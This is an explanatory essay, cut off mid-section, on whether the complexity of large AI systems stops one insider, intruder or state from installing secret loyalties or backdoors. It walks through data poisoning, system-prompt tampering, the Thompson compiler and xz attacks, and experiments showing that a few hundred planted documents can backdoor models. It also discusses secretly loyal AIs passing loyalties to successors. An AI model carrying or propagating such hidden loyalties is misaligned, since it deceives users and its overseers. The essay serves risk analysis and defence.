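# Does the complexity of large AI systems limit how easily one actor could change their goals?

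## How a large AI system gets its goals, and where they can be changed

Large AI systems such as Claude, Gemini and the GPT models are neural networks. Each contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. Training runs for weeks or months over trillions of words of text and produces the system's behavior.

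Many people and governments now rely on large AI systems, so it matters whether one person or organisation could shape the systems' goals for their own purposes. A common view is that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) takes so much data, so many steps and so many specialists to build that a lone employee, executive or intruder could not easily give it a new and harmful goal. Others think this complexity offers very little protection, or offers it only for now.

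Here, a *goal* is a result that a system's behaviour reliably promotes across varied situations, whatever is going on inside the system and whether or not it is conscious. A chatbot has the goal of selling a brand of kettle if it steers people towards that brand in shopping advice, wedding lists and short stories, but not if it praises the brand only once. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) similarly defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure. Nobody can test a model in every situation, so any claim that it has or lacks a goal rests on a sample of its behaviour. A *single actor* is one person, or one organisation acting as a unit, with no knowing help from anyone else on the developer's staff.

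### One model, from raw text to deployment

Commercial developers keep most of their training methods secret, so the clearest example is Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion or 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The institute published the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the larger model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and cost roughly $2.75 million.

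About 47 of those days went on pre-training and two shorter stages that follow it. In pre-training a model learns to predict text, and the larger Olmo was trained on some 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it crawled from the web. The text shapes the model's behaviour at this stage, so the first people to influence the model are those who wrote the text, nearly all of whom do not know they are contributing. Next, data staff at the Allen Institute started from about nine trillion tokens of cleaned text and composed a mix of about six trillion, leaving some documents out and repeating others that scored well for quality. Training engineers then run the job, restart it after crashes and decide which saved version to carry forward.

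According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the company trained Claude Opus 5 on more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The material came from public web archives, the code-sharing site GitHub, licensed and private collections, Anthropic's own web crawler, physical texts, the chats of users who allowed it, and employees' use of internal models. Outsiders can therefore put text where a developer is likely to collect it. Doing this to change how the trained model behaves is called data poisoning. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports one success, by a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, whose text in public code repositories let users bypass the safety restraints of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The paper also stresses that outsiders have little control, because the planted text may not survive filtering, the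 developer may not select it, and it may not have the intended effect.

The two shorter stages used about 100 billion tokens each and together took about two and a half days. Team members worked on separate data sources, and the team then tested candidate mixes centrally. Those tests measured how capable the resulting model was, not whose interests it served.

Post-training, the later training that shapes a model's conduct, took about nine days. The Olmo team showed the model example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally rewarded it for answers that passed a check, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. They ran each step several times with different settings before choosing a result. Other AI models wrote much of the example material, so whoever runs those models also influences the finished one. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's environmental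 impact, puts the computing used to generate this synthetic data at about 4.9 million processor-hours, compared with about 1.4 million, on faster chips, for the 56-day run.

Anthropic's post-training aims to instill the values in a written document the company calls a constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers, hired through outside platforms, who choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones. So contractors, data staff and training engineers all influence the model at this stage. Executives seldom handle the data, but they have a say in what the training aims at. Because most post-training data is private, Banerjee and Aarne think that tampering with it generally takes an insider, meaning someone with legitimate access to the developer's systems. They also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than text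 from the open web.

At deployment, the weights are a finished file on the developer's servers. Anyone who can replace this file can change which model runs, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to sign each saved version and verify where it came from. The developer, or a business that builds a product on the model, then adds a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before each conversation without changing the weights. The programmer Simon Willison has published a harmless example, in which Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 about events after its training cutoff and asks it to confirm them matter-of-factly if a user brings them up. Such text can affect the model considerably. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Filters around the model also matter. Fable 5.1 and Mythos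 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

### Where the goal is

In an ordinary program, the objective can sit on a single line. A route planner for delivery vans may contain an instruction to minimise fuel, and an engineer can change its goal by replacing "fuel" with "time". A trained network has no such line. Banerjee and Aarne draw the same contrast between conventional software, whose developers write explicit instructions, and frontier models, which pick up their behaviour from patterns in their training data. No single one of Olmo's 32 billion weights stands for "be helpful", and scrambling weights at random mostly makes a model worse, in a way that its developers can easily detect.

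Reading a goal from a network's weights is also hard. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, long hoped to reverse-engineer them almost completely. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes safety research to which that approach contributed nothing. Taking the difference between a network's internal activity on two prompts worked instead. I think such results suggest that a behaviour may be spread across a whole network and still respond to a fairly simple intervention.

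The training process also includes short texts, namely the constitution, the rule that assigns rewards, the list of data sources and the system prompt. One person could rewrite any of them in an afternoon. A model's goals are spread across its weights, which makes a finished model hard to change by hand. But this is much weaker evidence that its goals would be hard to change by altering what goes into training.

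### Four meanings of complexity

"Complexity" can refer to at least four different quantities in this debate, and evidence about one of them does not settle the others.

One measure of a model's complexity is its number of weights. Olmo 3 has up to 32 billion, while *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the figure for Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed. If having more weights protects a model, experiments should show that the same tampering works less well as models grow. A separate question is whether an attacker has to plant more material as the amount of training data rises, or whether a fixed amount is enough. Early results point to a small fixed amount for simple alterations.

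The number of training steps may also make a system's goals harder to change. The version of Olmo 3 for ordinary chat went through seven, from pre-training to the final round of training with rewards. Each later step might undo an earlier change and gives somebody a chance to notice it, so the relevant evidence is whether changes survive later training. A change made in the last step would have no later training to survive. But in a follow-up essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee doubts that attackers can count on there being a last step, because developers keep training frontier models after release.

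The Olmo 3 paper has 67 authors, 30 of them core contributors. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Headcount alone shows little about how easily one actor could change a system's goals, because most employees of a large company have no part in any particular training decision. The number of people who must approve a change or would see it matters more, and the evidence for that is in access rules, review procedures and past incidents.

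These quantities don't always grow together. The Allen Institute used the same main stages to train its 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight models. A company that automates its research could cut the number of people involved while its models and datasets keep growing.

### What an attacker might want to change

The smallest change is to edit the system prompt, as someone did at xAI with its chatbot Grok. The model follows the new instructions for as long as they stay in place. Removing a model's safeguards goes a little further. Developers do this themselves, and Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of its model, without safeguards, in some tests. An actor who got hold of such a version would have a more compliant tool, but the model would not have a new goal of its own.

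A constant bias, such as a political slant, appears whenever a model discusses the relevant subject. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying way of subverting a model, because evaluators can find it by asking many questions on that subject. Removing it is harder, because nobody can easily trace a slant to particular documents among trillions of tokens of training data. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so any test that lacks the trigger can miss it.

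The most ambitious alteration is a broad secret loyalty. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately installed, to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the model's principal. In the broad form, the model works out for itself when and how to help. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence for this, though later ones might soon have them. They also note that the method of installing a loyalty may be the same as for a backdoor, and that the difference may be in what the model can do. If they are right, a more ambitious attack need not take proportionally more work, and an old technique could become more dangerous simply because models improve.

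### Two scales for secret loyalties

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties on two scales. *Activation breadth* is how wide a range of situations activates the loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises this scale as running from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to a continuous assessment of the context by the model. *Action-space breadth* is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one action fixed in advance to whatever it decides for itself.

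Suppose that the principal is a village bakery. The four extremes would look something like this:

| | Action fixed in advance | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | When a user asks for a picnic menu for exactly eleven people, the model adds the bakery's ginger biscuits. | When a user names the village, the model looks for some way to help the bakery, perhaps a walking route past its door or a kind word about its bread. |
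| Model judges the moment | In every conversation the model watches for a natural opening, and there it adds the same sentence about Sunday opening hours. | In every conversation the model considers whether the bakery could gain anything, and decides how to bring that about or whether to leave it alone. |

A simple backdoor is the same kind of case as the picnic menu. A constant bias is harder to classify, because it appears widely but involves no judgement about when to act, and it may not serve any principal. Banerjee worries most about loyalties at the broad end of either scale. Secrecy is a separate condition. If the developer's published rules for the model included the bakery's arrangement, the loyalty would be overt. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny have some chance of dealing with overt loyalties.

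### Who the single actor might be

A junior researcher or engineer may have hands-on access to data, training code and weights, and attracts less attention than an executive would. But they have only their own permissions and skills to work with, and they risk prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. However, many executives could not do the technical work themselves, and an executive who gives it to a subordinate who understands its purpose has involved a second person.

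Outsiders range from a hobbyist who posts text on the web to a skilled intruder with stolen credentials. The hobbyist needs nobody's permission but has little control over the result. The intruder may gain some of an employee's access but may not know how the company works or who is watching. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also lists misaligned AI systems, acting alone or with people, as possible attackers. Attacks involving such systems are a different problem from a person or organisation choosing a model's goal, although they involve the same points of access.

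A state that recruits an insider at the developer has legitimate access as well as a large budget and hacking skill. It still counts as a single actor if no one else on the developer's staff knowingly helps it. A plan that needs recruits on several teams faces the obstacle described in the argument from complexity. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers, and Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at frontier companies by the time AI systems can do AI research.

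## Three views on whether complexity protects an AI system

Almost everyone in this debate accepts the same basic facts about how companies build a frontier model. Some conclude that a single actor would struggle to change the model's goals. Others think these facts make the attacker's work easier. A third group thinks complexity does hinder the most ambitious changes, but will not for long.

### The case that complexity protects

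Nobody seems to have published the protective argument in full, but it is fairly easy to reconstruct:

Premise 1: A model's goals depend on patterns across billions of weights, so nobody can change them by editing one place.

The second premise is that a change is useful to an attacker only if it produces the behaviour the attacker wants and little else, survives any later training, and passes the developer's tests undetected.

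Premise 3: Achieving all of this at once takes expertise in several fields, repeated trials and a lot of computing power.

Premise 4: No one person at a developer has all of these things, so the attacker needs accomplices.

Premise 5: Every accomplice adds to the risk that somebody exposes the plan.

One person probably cannot give a frontier model a subtle harmful goal, and a group large enough to do so will probably reveal what it is doing.

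Suppose the niece of the village bakery's owner works on post-training at an AI company. She wants the model to look out for the bakery's interests in every conversation and to behave normally otherwise. Her first attempt might make the model recommend ginger biscuits to someone asking about diabetes, or praise every bakery in the county, or do nothing at all. She can't know which until she tests the altered model, and each test uses processors that her colleagues also want. Even if she succeeds in March, the loyalty may fade in April when another team, unaware of it, trains the same model on new maths problems. She can't ask that team to check whether the loyalty survived without revealing what she did.

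Honest developers face much the same problem, though they have more advantages than an attacker. The Olmo team could repeat its post-training steps openly, consult colleagues and budget for failed runs. An attacker wants a more unusual behaviour and has to get it with fewer trials. An attacker's mistakes can also be easy to notice. Training on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes makes a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment, and such a model is of little use to someone who wants to avoid detection.

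Few published sources, if any, defend complexity as a permanent barrier. The published claims are narrower, and they come from people who worry a great deal about secret loyalties. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) judged that it would "currently be very difficult" to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. Developers could already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a large amount of technical work. This was an expert judgement, not a measurement, made in April 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now.

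Davidson and colleagues make an important exception in a note, where they allow that an attacker may well be able to plant a simple backdoor. They reserve the term "secret loyalty" for systems that are "reliably and flexibly optimising for the interest of their true controllers". Their claim of difficulty therefore applies to the niece's plan for a model that constantly considers the bakery's interests, but not to a simple backdoor that makes a model add biscuits to the menu for a picnic of exactly eleven people.

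A year later, in May 2026, Banerjee reached a similar view in the essay on secretly loyal AIs, arguing that the work would probably be too hard for an individual researcher without substantial help from AI, partly because the change would have to last. In Banerjee's example, an attacker intervenes in month nine of a one-year training run. The legitimate training in the last three months might then remove the loyalty, so the attacker would also have to make it durable. Banerjee suggests, more tentatively, that the change may be hard to hide. An attacker usually wants to know whether it has worked, which requires a test that reveals it, and the developer might find the same test.

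Installing a sophisticated loyalty is even harder for outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether planting text in pre-training data could ever work, because such a loyalty may require more precise changes than this indirect method allows.

The premises about aim, durability and concealment are plausible for a broad loyalty, but much less so for a backdoor or a constant bias. The step from needing many skills to needing many accomplices is weaker. An attacker may need many experts without needing any of them to work for the developer, so complexity would be a far smaller obstacle to an intelligence service than to an individual with few resources. Davidson and colleagues expect major foreign adversaries to have some insiders at one another's top AI projects, and they think a few such people could accomplish a lot with huge hacking and research efforts behind them at home. A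 state could employ one engineer inside the company and fifty specialists in its own laboratory, who might be people who keep secrets for a living.

### How fast the risk of exposure grows

Only the last premise can be modelled with simple arithmetic. Suppose each participant independently has the same probability *p* of exposing the plan, whether through a bad conscience, a quarrel or carelessness. One participant keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* participants all keep it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

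Suppose *p*, the chance that any one person reveals the plan, is 5% over the plan's whole life. A lone attacker then stays hidden 95% of the time. Ten participants all keep quiet about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599), and fifty do so only about 8% of the time. Recruitment lowers the chance of secrecy further, because people who refuse to join also know about the plan. If half the people the attacker approaches refuse, recruiting ten accomplices means that twenty people know about the plan, and the chance that they all keep quiet falls to about 36%.

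The 5% is only an illustration. If someone had measured it, these figures would be good news for AI companies, but the best-known attempt at a real estimate is much lower. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) based this estimate on three secrets that had come out: PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and a scandal at the FBI, whose forensic staff had given misleading evidence in court.

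For each secret Grimes needed the number of people who might have known and the time until exposure. The model treats leaks as rare, independent events. If *N* people each leak with probability *p* per year, the chance *L* that the secret has come out after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks in a given year. Grimes assumed that *L* was at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for *p*. The result is about 4.1 leaks per million people per year for PRISM (30,000 people, six years), 4.2 for Tuskegee (6,700 people, 25 years), and 245 for the FBI case (500 people, six years).

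Putting these rates back into the equation for small groups produces the following chances that a plan stays secret:

| People who know | 5% each over the whole plan | Grimes's lowest rate, five years | Grimes's highest rate, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.998% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.98% | 98.8% |
| 50 | 8% | 99.9% | 94.1% |

People usually cite Grimes, correctly, for the claim that large conspiracies get exposed. At the paper's lowest leak rate, a group of about 2,500 has a 5% chance of exposure within five years, and a fake Moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would almost certainly be exposed within four. But a plot inside an AI company would need far fewer than 2,500 people. For groups of ten or fifty, the same equation makes secrecy close to certain, so if the rates are right, the last premise of the protective argument gives it almost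 no support.

There are good reasons to doubt the rates, though some errors make them too low and others too high. Grimes deliberately counted all 30,000 NSA staff as people who knew about PRISM, though the true number was probably far smaller, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. This lowers the leak rate roughly in proportion to the overcount. If only 300 knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher, and fifty conspirators would have about a 90% chance of keeping their secret for five years instead of 99.9%.

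In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that all three secrets came out, and that nobody can count the ones that never did. A sample of only exposed secrets will tend to make secrets look more likely to leak than they are. Grimes concedes that this bias is possible but expects the inflated headcounts, which bias the estimate the other way, to outweigh it. Hagen also finds that the cases differ too much to support a general rate. For example, researchers published the Tuskegee study openly in medical journals, while Snowden's disclosures took extraordinary planning and personal risk.

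The equation also had a mathematical fault, which a reader pointed out three days after publication in a comment on the journal's website (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). It fails when the number of conspirators changes over time. The magazine Little Atoms reported that several statisticians agreed, and also asked why a person's chance of leaking should stay the same for years. Grimes replaced the equation that March (Grimes, 2016, *Correction*). The old and new versions give the same answer for a group of constant size, so the fault does not affect the table above.

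Another objection matters more for AI companies. Hagen reports the philosopher M Dentith's observation that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst took no part in the fraud he exposed at an FBI laboratory, and Peter Buxtun learned about Tuskegee through a job at the Public Health Service. These cases therefore reveal little about how often accomplices confess, but they do suggest that a colleague who was never in on a secret can expose it. In a company of thousands, any colleague who sees the data or the test results could expose a lone attacker, even though *n* equals one. The number of bystanders who can see the evidence may matter more than the number of accomplices.

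But a witness also needs someone who will listen. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to superiors between 1992 and 1997 before the scandal became public. Exposure may also come too late. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. If someone alters a model to influence an election in November, revealing the change the following spring will not undo that influence. Dentith adds that participants need not know what they are taking part in. An executive could ask a data team for a batch of examples and give an innocent explanation, and the team would not know there was anything to report.

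Together, these criticisms leave the leak rate uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more, so the arithmetic cannot show that a group of ten would fail. It does show that an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on whether they need anyone else's help.

### The case that complexity helps the attacker

People who reject the argument that complexity protects an AI system say that altering a system can take far fewer people than building it. A developer needs a large staff because the model has to be good at many things at once, such as law, chemistry and Portuguese. An attacker can rely on the staff's work for those abilities and change only one thing. Similarly, an aeroplane takes thousands of people to build, but damaging one doesn't require thousands.

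Size also makes a change harder to find. A person who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 30,000 years to get through the six trillion tokens that the Allen Institute put together for Olmo 3. Developers can use software to read the data, but they have to specify what it should look for. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag a change to a program's code, whereas poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. Specialisation may also make changes harder to find. If one team chooses the data, another writes the reward rules and a third runs the tests, each can assume that somebody else has checked the rest.

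The classic illustration is older than large AI systems. In his prize lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), a creator of the Unix operating system, described what he called the cutest program he had ever written. He began with the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. Programmers use the existing version of a compiler to build the next one.

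Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognised the source code of Unix's login program and mistranslated it. The resulting login program accepted each user's proper password, and also one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so Thompson added a second one, which made the compiler put both changes back in whenever it translated a clean copy of its own source code. Thompson could then delete every suspicious line from the source code. Programmers could read all the source code for the compiler and for login, find nothing wrong, rebuild both, and still get a login program that let Thompson in as any user.

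Thompson did this alone inside a system that many people had built, and the system's layers hid the tampering. He concluded that checking source code offers no protection against tampering at a lower level, and that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's notes on the lecture, Thompson later confirmed that he had used the trick internally, and someone discovered it because the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself.

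A more recent case involved a real attacker. XZ Utils, maintained by Lasse Collin, is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan submitted a small, harmless improvement, then kept sending good ones. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), several other people complained on the project's mailing list in the spring and summer of 2022 that it moved too slowly, and pressed Collin to hand over control. Their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, and these people were probably invented. Collin, who had mentioned long-term mental health problems and called xz "an unpaid hobby project", gave Tan more and more responsibility.

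By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and The Intercept (2024) notes that a co-maintainer needed nobody else's approval. On 24 February 2024 Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on affected computers without logging in. Over the following weeks Tan lobbied the makers of several Linux systems to adopt that version.

Andres Freund, a software developer, stopped the plan by accident. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he describes noticing that logins on a test system were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. In one comparison, a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 seconds without it. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, traced the delay to the backdoor and published the finding on 29 March,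 about five weeks after the release. By then, the compromised versions had mostly reached test editions of Linux.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a team. Either way, Jia Tan fits the definition of a single actor, because Collin was deceived rather than recruited. Thousands of people build Linux and many millions of computers depend on it, but only one person had to approve changes to this component, and the attacker became that person. The invented complainers also bear on the premise about accomplices, because they show that an attacker who needs many people can sometimes invent them.

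Still, the case supports the protective view more than its critics tend to admit, because a complex system has many parts that an intruder does not control. Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, calls the backdoor incredibly complex, and installing it took more than two years of patient and competent work. The new release then caused crashes on one Linux system and the backdoor set off error reports on others, so Tan had to issue a repaired version two weeks later. Meanwhile, as Cox records, an unrelated cleanup of another component was about to remove the connection that the backdoor relied on, which may have hurried the attacker.

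The xz backdoor has the same selection problem as Grimes's three scandals. It is famous because Freund found it, whereas a successful attack would have gone undiscovered, so the case can't be used to estimate how often such attacks fail.

### Where the comparison with trained models breaks down

Thompson and Tan both wrote exact instructions. Thompson could predict what the altered compiler would do with the login program and confirm it by running the program once. Someone who tampers with training data only influences what a model learns, and has to sample the model's behaviour to find out how. In this respect ordinary software is much easier to subvert than a neural network, so the two cases make a single attacker's control over a model look more precise than it would be.

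The altered compiler also copied the trick exactly into every later version. A new AI model does not automatically inherit its predecessor's weights, and developers often train one from scratch. Older models write much of the training material for newer ones, but a hidden goal is not guaranteed to pass through it intact.

Other differences favour the attacker. An annotated copy of Thompson's lecture mentions a defence against his trick. Programmers can rebuild the suspect compiler using a second, unrelated compiler and compare the result with the original. If the two differ by even one byte without an innocent explanation, something is wrong. This works because compiling the same source code in the same way should give the same output. Training large models is much less repeatable. Two untampered runs that take the same data in a different order produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't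 prove tampering. There is also no readable source code for a model's goals that could serve as the clean version.

Freund noticed the xz backdoor because its extra code caused a half-second delay. A hidden loyalty in a model also need not cause any delay, because a neural network of a given design does roughly the same arithmetic for each word it produces, whatever values its weights have. Users would have to notice something odd in what the model said or did. A popular model has many millions of users, which helps, but very few of them can investigate further. Freund could take the software apart on his own machine and ask strangers to check his findings, while a customer who suspects a commercial frontier model can do little more than ask it more questions.

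A change to an AI system's goals would probably also be harder to repair than the xz backdoor, which Linux suppliers dealt with within hours by going back to an older version. An AI company can also go back to an earlier saved version of a model, but it has to know when the change was introduced, and it may lose months of later training.

The two cases support the claims that one actor can alter a system that thousands of people built and that the system's size can hide the change. They give little reason to think that one actor could install a precise and lasting goal in a frontier model.

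### The case that the barrier is real but temporary

Davidson and colleagues, like Banerjee, think that complexity made a broad secret loyalty difficult to install when they wrote, but that this protection won't last. They also accept that simple backdoors are already feasible, so in their view the protection has only ever applied to more ambitious changes.

The strongest reason to call the barrier temporary is that it rests mostly on the need for human labour. An attacker needs expertise, patience for repeated trials and several helpers because, until recently, only people could do the work. AI companies are trying hard to build systems that can do it. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive with exclusive access to AI systems that are good at AI research, who could have those systems do all the work of inserting a loyalty without recruiting any engineers. If AI systems had also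 replaced most of the human developers, few people would be left to notice, and the risk of exposure would be roughly that of one person acting alone.

Another part of the barrier may disappear without any effort from attackers. Developers are already improving the awareness and independence that a broad loyalty requires, because customers want an assistant that understands what they want and notices opportunities. Banerjee thinks that models already understand a principal's goals well enough for such loyalty, or soon will, and expects the danger to become serious within a few years, once AI systems can train their own successors.

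Davidson and colleagues worry most about a scenario in which secretly loyal AI systems help build the next generation and pass the loyalty on. They expect the first insertion of this loyalty to be the hard part, since other AI systems in the company might detect it and object. The compromised systems would then help with later insertions.

The prediction that complexity is only a temporary barrier could be wrong, because the progress that gives attackers easier access to expertise also gives it to the people who check models. Davidson and colleagues say that detection will become more sophisticated too, and that installing a loyalty might require training so unusual that anyone with access to the training data could spot it. But they worry that outside auditors may have to work with weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, and that the company may not let them see its data or the inside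 of its models. Banerjee regards concealment as the least certain of the conditions for a catastrophe, but doubts that defenders can rely on the difficulty of concealment to hold attackers back as models improve. If companies devoted as much of their new AI labour to checking models as to building them, the barrier could last much longer than either Banerjee or Davidson and colleagues expect.

The other side also objects that the difficulty of instilling broader loyalties is not very reassuring if a simple backdoor in a widely used model can do serious harm. For example, an attacker who wants insecure code in a rival country's power stations does not need a model that thinks deeply about its principal's interests.

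### The points in dispute

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and evidence bears on all of them.

One kind of complexity is model size. If extra weights and training data don't make an attack more work, they may only make it easier to hide.

The argument that complexity protects an AI system depends on its goals being hard to change precisely. Experimenters can test this by training a model towards a particular loyalty, looking for side effects in unrelated conversations and checking whether the loyalty survives further training. Thompson's compiler and the xz backdoor provide no evidence on this, since neither involved a system that learns.

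The number of insiders needed depends on how a company is run rather than on its neural networks. An AI company that requires two engineers to approve every change to its training data is in a different position from xz, a software project that one tired volunteer maintained alone.

Automation could change the answers to all the other questions. If AI systems can supply the skill and labour, an attacker may no longer need accomplices. The outcome would then depend on whether those same systems, or the people still involved, are monitoring for an attack.

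## Whether larger models are harder to alter

Developers usually increase the number of weights and the amount of training data together, and either increase could make a model harder to alter. A model with more weights might keep more of its old behaviour after an alteration, and a larger training set might dilute any data an attacker plants in it.

### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pre-training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an enormous amount of planted material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The main runs used about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given amount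 of computing power.

The planted behaviour was a simple backdoor, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already indicated visibly damaged text. The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. It was about as strong in the largest model as in the smallest, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

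The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000. A model with *N* weights trains on about 20*N* tokens under the standard rule, and the planted share is therefore

420,000 / 20*N* = 21,000 / *N*

The share halves each time the model doubles in size. The table compares this with the number of documents an attacker would need if the share were 0.1%, as previously assumed.

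| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 5.5 trillion | 0.000008% | about 3.3 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | over 10 trillion | under 0.000005% | about 6 million or more |

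The last two rows are only calculations, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison Olmo 3 or Claude. One reason for caution is that Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per weight, whereas Souly and colleagues went no higher than 40. Banerjee and Aarne take the experiment to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. That goes well beyond the evidence, since the largest model tested had 13 billion weights.

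The number of planted examples matters more than their share of the training data, Souly and colleagues suggest, because a model needs a certain number of training updates that include them, however much clean text comes in between. Clean text also almost never contains the trigger phrase, so it does little to teach the model a different response to that phrase.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only after a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of planted examples. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

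The number of planted examples needed is not exactly constant, though, and adding clean data can still defeat an attacker who has planted barely enough. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model with eight billion weights learned to answer a user called Michael in German from 500 planted examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Adding more clean data weakened the habit when there were 500 planted examples, but with 1,500, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples.

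Dilution also protects against a cruder kind of attack, one that just makes the model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share *ε* of the training text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They found that roughly

Δ ≈ *Cε*^*a*

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the damage follows the share, so an attacker who wants to lower a model's general quality has to plant more as the dataset grows. An attacker who wants one response to one trigger apparently does not.

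### Behaviours closer to a goal

Writing gibberish after a trigger is not a goal in the sense used here. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and the 2026 pre-training experiments on this question used smaller models than they did.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. They wanted the agents to run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which was planted text, so only the number of weights differed.

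With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the agents ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 13% of prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. In single attempts the rates were about 1%, 11% and 51%. The results varied widely between repeated runs (from 24% to 84% for the middle model on the 32-attempt measure), but the rates rose with model size, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were harder to alter.

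But 0.1% of this dataset is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 of these shorter documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 documents, the backdoor failed at every model size. With 50,000 documents and the weaker kind of trigger, the smallest and largest models produced the command for fewer than 1% of prompts, and the middle one for 21%. These were single runs, and the results were too erratic to show whether planting this behaviour takes a fixed number of documents across model sizes.

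Getting a model to produce a harmful command therefore seems to take far more planted text than getting it to produce gibberish. Some of the difference may come from the tests, since Hu and colleagues measured their agents after post-training and Souly and colleagues measured theirs before it. But *PoisonForge* (2026), a set of fine-tuning experiments, had a similar result. In every model tested, planting a bias became steadily harder as the text the model had to write grew from 100 words to 1,000.

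A constant bias is a little closer to a goal than behaviour that needs a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They compared how often each model and an untampered model of the same size preferred the favoured company.

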